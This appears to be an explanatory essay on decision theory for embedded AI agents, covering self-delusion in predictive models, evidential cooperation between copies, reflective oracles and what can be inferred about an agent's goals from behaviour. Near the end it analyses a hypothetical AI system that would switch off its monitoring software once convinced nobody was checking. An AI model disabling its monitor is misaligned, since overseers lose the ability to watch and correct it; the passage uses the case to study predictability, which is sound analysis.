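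Even a well-tested value can go out of date. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this kind of learning retrospective because the system improves its behaviour against past data. That works if the environment stays the same, but not if it contains other agents that are also learning.

Other systems, such as the MuZero family of game-playing programs, learn a model of what follows each action and use it to plan several steps ahead. P_A is then an explicit part of the system, although its data still come from actions the system has taken. Agents built on language models also start from a predictor, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually use it only to initialise the agent's behaviour, then train that behaviour on rewards without using the predictor to plan.

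### When a system mistakes its own output for evidence

One way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it on records in which actions and observations alternate. When the next item is an action, the system carries out its own prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) showed that this does not work in general, because the system can mistake its own actions for evidence about its task, an error the paper calls a delusion.

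*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example from trading. An expert knows whether a price is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. The record of these trades leaves out what the expert knew and shows a profit after every purchase and sale. A model trained on it therefore predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. When the model trades for itself, without the expert's information, it makes a profit only half the time if rises and falls are equally common.

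When a model trained to imitate an expert generates a sequence of actions, it treats its own earlier actions as if the expert had chosen them, so its mistakes can build up. Suppose the price moves in the same direction over several trades, and the expert makes the right trade 90% of the time, whether the price is rising or falling. The model starts with a probability of 0.5 for a rise and happens to buy. Since the expert usually buys before a rise, the model's probability for a rise goes up to 0.9. It now buys again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, its probability for a rise becomes 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even though it has learned nothing new about the market.

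Language models can make the same mistake with facts. In another example from the same paper, a model isn't sure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input includes that guess, and the model treats it as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

Ortega and colleagues propose to fix this by treating an action as an intervention once the system has generated it. As in the earlier formula for do(A), the model then weights what the expert may have known by its probability before the action, not its probability given the action. If the expert is always right, conditioning on buying gives a 100% chance of profit, while intervening gives 50%. The model can still learn from the result. If buying loses money, it can infer that the price was falling.

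To predict the effects of its own actions, a system needs a causal model, and a record of what happened doesn't provide one. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that the model learns to predict observations from what actually happened, but learns actions from a teacher who indicates what the expert would have done at that point. This is meant to prevent delusions, in which the model treats its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. They add that delusions don't arise if no hidden factor affects both the actions and the observations, and that in many domains they may not matter much.

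*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* also describes a subtler failure, in which a model evaluates an action as if someone else would make its later choices. Suppose a bold opening move is worth 10 with the right follow-up and 0 without it, while a safe move is worth 5. If the players in the training data found the follow-up only 40% of the time, the bold move has an average value of 4, so the model plays safe, even if it would always have found the follow-up itself. Retraining the model on its own actions can correct both failures, because the data then come from the agent that will act, though in this example the model would have to try the bold move at least sometimes.

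### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of agents that learn about the world from their own actions. They want agents to be able to predict other agents that are predicting them, so each agent has to model itself as part of the world.

They call an observation together with its reward a percept, and a *universe* is a probability distribution over sequences of alternating actions and percepts. A universe thus describes the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. The agent spreads its belief over many universes. If λ is a universe, h the history so far and w(λ | h) the agent's degree of belief in λ, then taking action a changes this belief to

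w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ is the average of all the universes, weighted by belief. The agent's probability for the next percept e is then

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).

These conditional probabilities are the agent's action-outcome model. Because the agent plans with them, it follows a step-by-step version of evidential decision theory (EDT). A causal version would use w(λ | h) in the second formula, so that beliefs change only in response to percepts. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

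Ortega and colleagues would call some of these inferences delusions. Whether an inference is a delusion depends on who is acting. If another player runs the same program as the agent, the agent's choice is good evidence of what the other player will choose. The trading model's purchase would be evidence about the market only if the model could see what the expert saw. An agent that considered both universes in which its actions reflect hidden knowledge and universes in which they don't might be fooled at first, but its losses would be evidence against the first kind.

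Meulemans and colleagues show how evidential reasoning can lead to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player cares only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier twin dilemma. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of it, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same range of policies. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the players are copies is

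α / [α + (1 − α) × m].

Cooperating gains 1 if they are copies and loses 1 if they aren't, so the agent cooperates once this probability exceeds one half.

For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the probability m that a random policy defects in all of the first k rounds is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ᵏ. After three rounds, m is about 0.169 and the probability of a copy is about 0.40, so both agents defect again. After four rounds, m is about 0.109 and the probability of a copy is just over 0.50, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because even an endless run of identical moves wouldn't make the probability of a copy high enough for them to cooperate.

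The result therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues favour the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can describe. A universe with two copies of an agent takes a roughly half as long description as one with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. They prove that this prior always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its surroundings, whichever language the programs are written in. An agent whose starting beliefs contain no such link behaves exactly like one that models only its environment.

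### Including the agent among its own hypotheses

These agents' predictions of both their percepts and their own actions converge to the true probabilities if their hypotheses include the true universe with positive probability. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is sufficient even if other agents keep learning.

When agents reason about each other, it is hard to ensure that each agent's model includes the policy the other actually follows. Suppose Ann has a list of policies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a similar list for Ann. Ann's best policy given her list may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his own best policy may change to one that isn't on Ann's list, and if Ann adds that one, her best policy may change again.

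AIXI runs into this problem because its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to embed AIXI, in which a single universal predictor forecasts both its actions and its percepts. This version's behaviour still falls outside its own hypotheses, and it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences.

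Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than q, even when that program can consult the oracle.

A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. A definite "yes" would make it output 0 and a definite "no" would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly q, which is one half here. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such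 questions consistently.

With a reflective oracle, an agent can consider every computable universe and also universes that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative called a reflective universal inductor, which directly answers questions about the agent's own predictor. It handles non-halting programs more naturally, but it requires every agent to start with the same beliefs and plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

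They then prove that in repeated games, such agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, while standard game theory allows only defection in a single round. A similar result holds in more general environments, where agents have private information and don't know in advance how rewards work.

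### Actions the agent expects not to take

The formula for ρ(e | h, a) is undefined if the agent assigns zero probability to action a. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that every possible history has a positive probability. They note that including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

This makes the value well defined but not necessarily sensible. A universe where the warehouse robot never takes the ramp contains no information about what would happen if it did. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that it lives in such a universe and assigns the remaining 1% to the random universe, where success and failure are equally likely. When it considers taking the ramp, all its belief moves to the random universe, so it gives the ramp a 50% chance of success, even in the building where the ramp succeeds 84% of the time. The cosmic-ray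 example had the same problem.

An agent that becomes certain of its own behaviour in the limit loses even this small probability. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing values by looking at a series of models in which the probability of the untaken action shrinks towards zero. But different series can give different answers. Here are two for an agent that always cooperates with its twin:

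| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I defect | If I defected, the other would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 1 − ε | ε | 0 | defect |
| Second series | 1 − ε | 0 | ε | cooperate |

As ε goes to zero, both series approach certain mutual cooperation, so they match on everything that happens. They differ on the value of defecting, which is 1 under the first and 3 under the second. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is the agent's best choice only under the first. In a stricter version of the equilibrium, all the agents work out what an unexpected action would imply from the same distribution over the allowed universes, but someone has to supply that distribution.

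Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in the general setting, for any environment and any fixed way of behaving, some beliefs make that behaviour a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may be convinced that every alternative leads to disaster, and since it never tries one, it never sees evidence against this belief. Agents that look ahead have a reason to experiment when the information would be useful, but this often isn't enough to overcome a strong enough fear. They suggest more active exploration and leave it to future work to adapt existing methods to agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world are linked.

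Planning only a few steps ahead causes another problem. Such agents use their self-predictions to estimate what they will do after the steps they have planned. This could in principle extend their foresight, since planning one step while predicting that your later self will also plan one step is like planning two. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this would work for any reasonable set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a counterexample with a Solomonoff prior, in which an agent with a fixed planning horizon never reaches the best policy, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The agent does reach that policy if its horizon grows without limit.

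The oracles also make these agents impossible to run as described. They let an agent predict itself consistently, but they don't show how a limited agent should reason about its own program while it is still working out what the program does. Meulemans and colleagues leave functional decision theory aside because they find it hard to formalize in their setting.

### Theorems about what capable agents must have learned

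An agent that does well in enough situations may need to have learned a model of its world, whatever its design. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a sensor that reports whether the floor is wet. If someone hoses down the floor, the robot should rely on the sensor and take the lift. If someone splashes water on the sensor alone, it should ignore the reading. The reading is the same in both cases, so to choose well after being told of either change, the robot must distinguish readings caused by a wet floor from readings with another cause. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent chooses optimally under a large enough range of such changes, one can reconstruct the causal model from its choices, or an approximate model if it chooses nearly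 optimally.

The theorem assumes that the best choice changes with the circumstances, and it covers almost all decision problems of the relevant type. It also assumes that the action affects the payoff but none of the background variables, as when the choice of route doesn't affect the floor. The causal model it recovers therefore describes the background, not the action's effects.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to the action-outcome model. They consider an environment that the agent can observe fully and in which it can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, including some with many steps, and succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. They prove that one can then estimate these probabilities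 from the agent's choices. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent gets more competent.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, we could tell the robot that it will make 100 trips by ramp and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. If the ramp succeeds 60% of the time, a capable robot will choose "more than r" when r is 59 and "at most r" when r is 60. From this switch, we can infer that it treats the ramp's success rate as about 60%. We can learn this from its choices between unusual goals even if it never uses the ramp for ordinary deliveries.

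According to the same paper, an agent that only has to handle goals about its next step doesn't need such a model. The theorem also describes an environment that responds only to the agent's actions, so it doesn't settle how the agent would treat Newcomb's predictor or a twin, which respond to the agent's program. Researchers call results of this kind selection theorems, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops them for decisions under uncertainty.

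### Testing language models on Newcomb-like questions

A more direct approach is to ask language models what they would do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems to measure how alike two models are. Some questions test a model's *attitude*, including one based on the twin prisoner's dilemma, on which EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree. Others test *capability*, for example by asking whether someone about to face a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. Buying the mask would be a case of paying to avoid information, which came up earlier as an odd consequence of EDT.

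The similarity of two models is the share of questions they answer identically. Two models that answered at random would agree on about 34.1% of them. A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean they share a decision theory. For example, if two models each answered 90% of the capability questions correctly, they would have to agree on at least 80% of those questions, even if they chose differently in Newcomb's problem.

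Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset in 2024 that also separates capability from attitude. They found that attitudes differed considerably between models but were fairly consistent across question types within each model, and that more capable models tended to favour EDT. The models they tested are at least two years old, and newer ones may answer differently.

Answers to such questions show which arguments a model endorses, but not how it evaluates its own options when it acts. A model trained on many defences of one-boxing may still have learned from rewards to behave in a way that fits CDT, like the exploring agent that learned to take both boxes.

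### What an observer can infer from behaviour

People who want to know what an AI system is trying to achieve often have little to go on except what it does. The expected utility formula has two inputs, so one choice can have very different explanations. Suppose we see the warehouse robot take the ramp:

| Explanation | Success by ramp | Success by lift | Utility of success | Utility of failure | EU of ramp | EU of lift |
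|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cart to arrive, but relies on the operator's log | 0.84 | 0.725 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.725 |
| Wants the cart not to arrive, and knows the real rates | 0.6 | 0.825 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.175 |

A helpful robot with mistaken beliefs about the success rates and a hostile robot with correct ones both maximise expected utility by taking the ramp. We could tell them apart by convincing whichever robot we had of the correct rates, because only the helpful one would switch to the lift, but we would have to be sure that it had believed us.

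More observations help only if we can rule out some possible models. As long as an agent cares about anything, we can explain any choice by supposing that it expected the chosen action to bring the best outcome for certain and every other action to bring the worst. We can also explain any choice by supposing that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour therefore usually assume that the observer knows how actions affect the environment and that the agent chooses reasonably well.

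Richens, Abel and colleagues' method works in the opposite direction, with the observer setting the agent's goals and inferring its model. Neither approach recovers both the goals and the model from behaviour alone.

Behaviour may not show whether an agent reasons evidentially or causally. Meulemans and colleagues compare their cooperating agent with one that thinks its environment copies its move. The first cooperates because its choice is evidence about its twin, and the second because it wrongly thinks its choice *causes* the twin to cooperate. In the general setting, the two kinds of agent have the same possible equilibria.

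### Will advanced AI act as an expected utility maximiser?

Some people argue that advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers because systems that violate the axioms can lose money for nothing, as in the money pumps discussed earlier. If we can choose any action-outcome model, this prediction rules out no behaviour, because every choice maximises expected utility under some model and utility function. The prediction restricts behaviour only if we also make assumptions about what the system thinks its actions would lead to.

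These assumptions matter most for actions that a system has never taken. Suppose an AI system could switch off the software that monitors it, but never did so during testing. Leaving the monitor on gives it an 80% chance of finishing its task, which is worth 1 to it. Here are two possible explanations:

- It cares only about the task, and thinks that if it switched off the monitor, there would be a 90% chance of someone catching and stopping it. Switching off the monitor is therefore worth 0.1, and leaving it on is worth 0.8.
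- It thinks that nobody would notice and that it would then be sure to finish, but being unmonitored has a utility of −1 for it. Switching off the monitor is therefore worth 1 − 1 = 0, and leaving it on is again worth 0.8.

Both systems produce the same test results. But if the first became convinced that nobody was checking, switching off the monitor would have an expected utility of 1, and it would do so. The second would still leave the monitor on. Knowing that both are expected utility maximisers doesn't help us predict whether a system would switch the monitor off.

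A defender of the argument can reply that we don't need to identify the system's model exactly. We can explain a chess program's moves without any theory of counterfactuals by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. The more capable a system is, the more accurate its model of ordinary tasks has to be, and Richens and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim under certain assumptions. We can then substitute our own knowledge of the environment for the system's model and infer its goals from what it does. The system can likewise make good decisions with a roughly correct model, as long as its errors are too small to change the ranking of its options. For instance, if the robot's estimates for the lift and the ramp are each within 0.1 of the true values, 0.825 and 0.6, it still takes the lift.

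This reply is convincing for tasks that a system performs often, in surroundings that don't depend on how it makes decisions. It is weaker for an action the system has always avoided, because experience may never have corrected its estimate of the outcome, and the error could be large. It is also weaker when other agents run the same program or can predict the system. Even if the system then knows everything about its surroundings, its choice still depends on whether it treats its action as evidence, as a cause, or as the output of a program that others also run.
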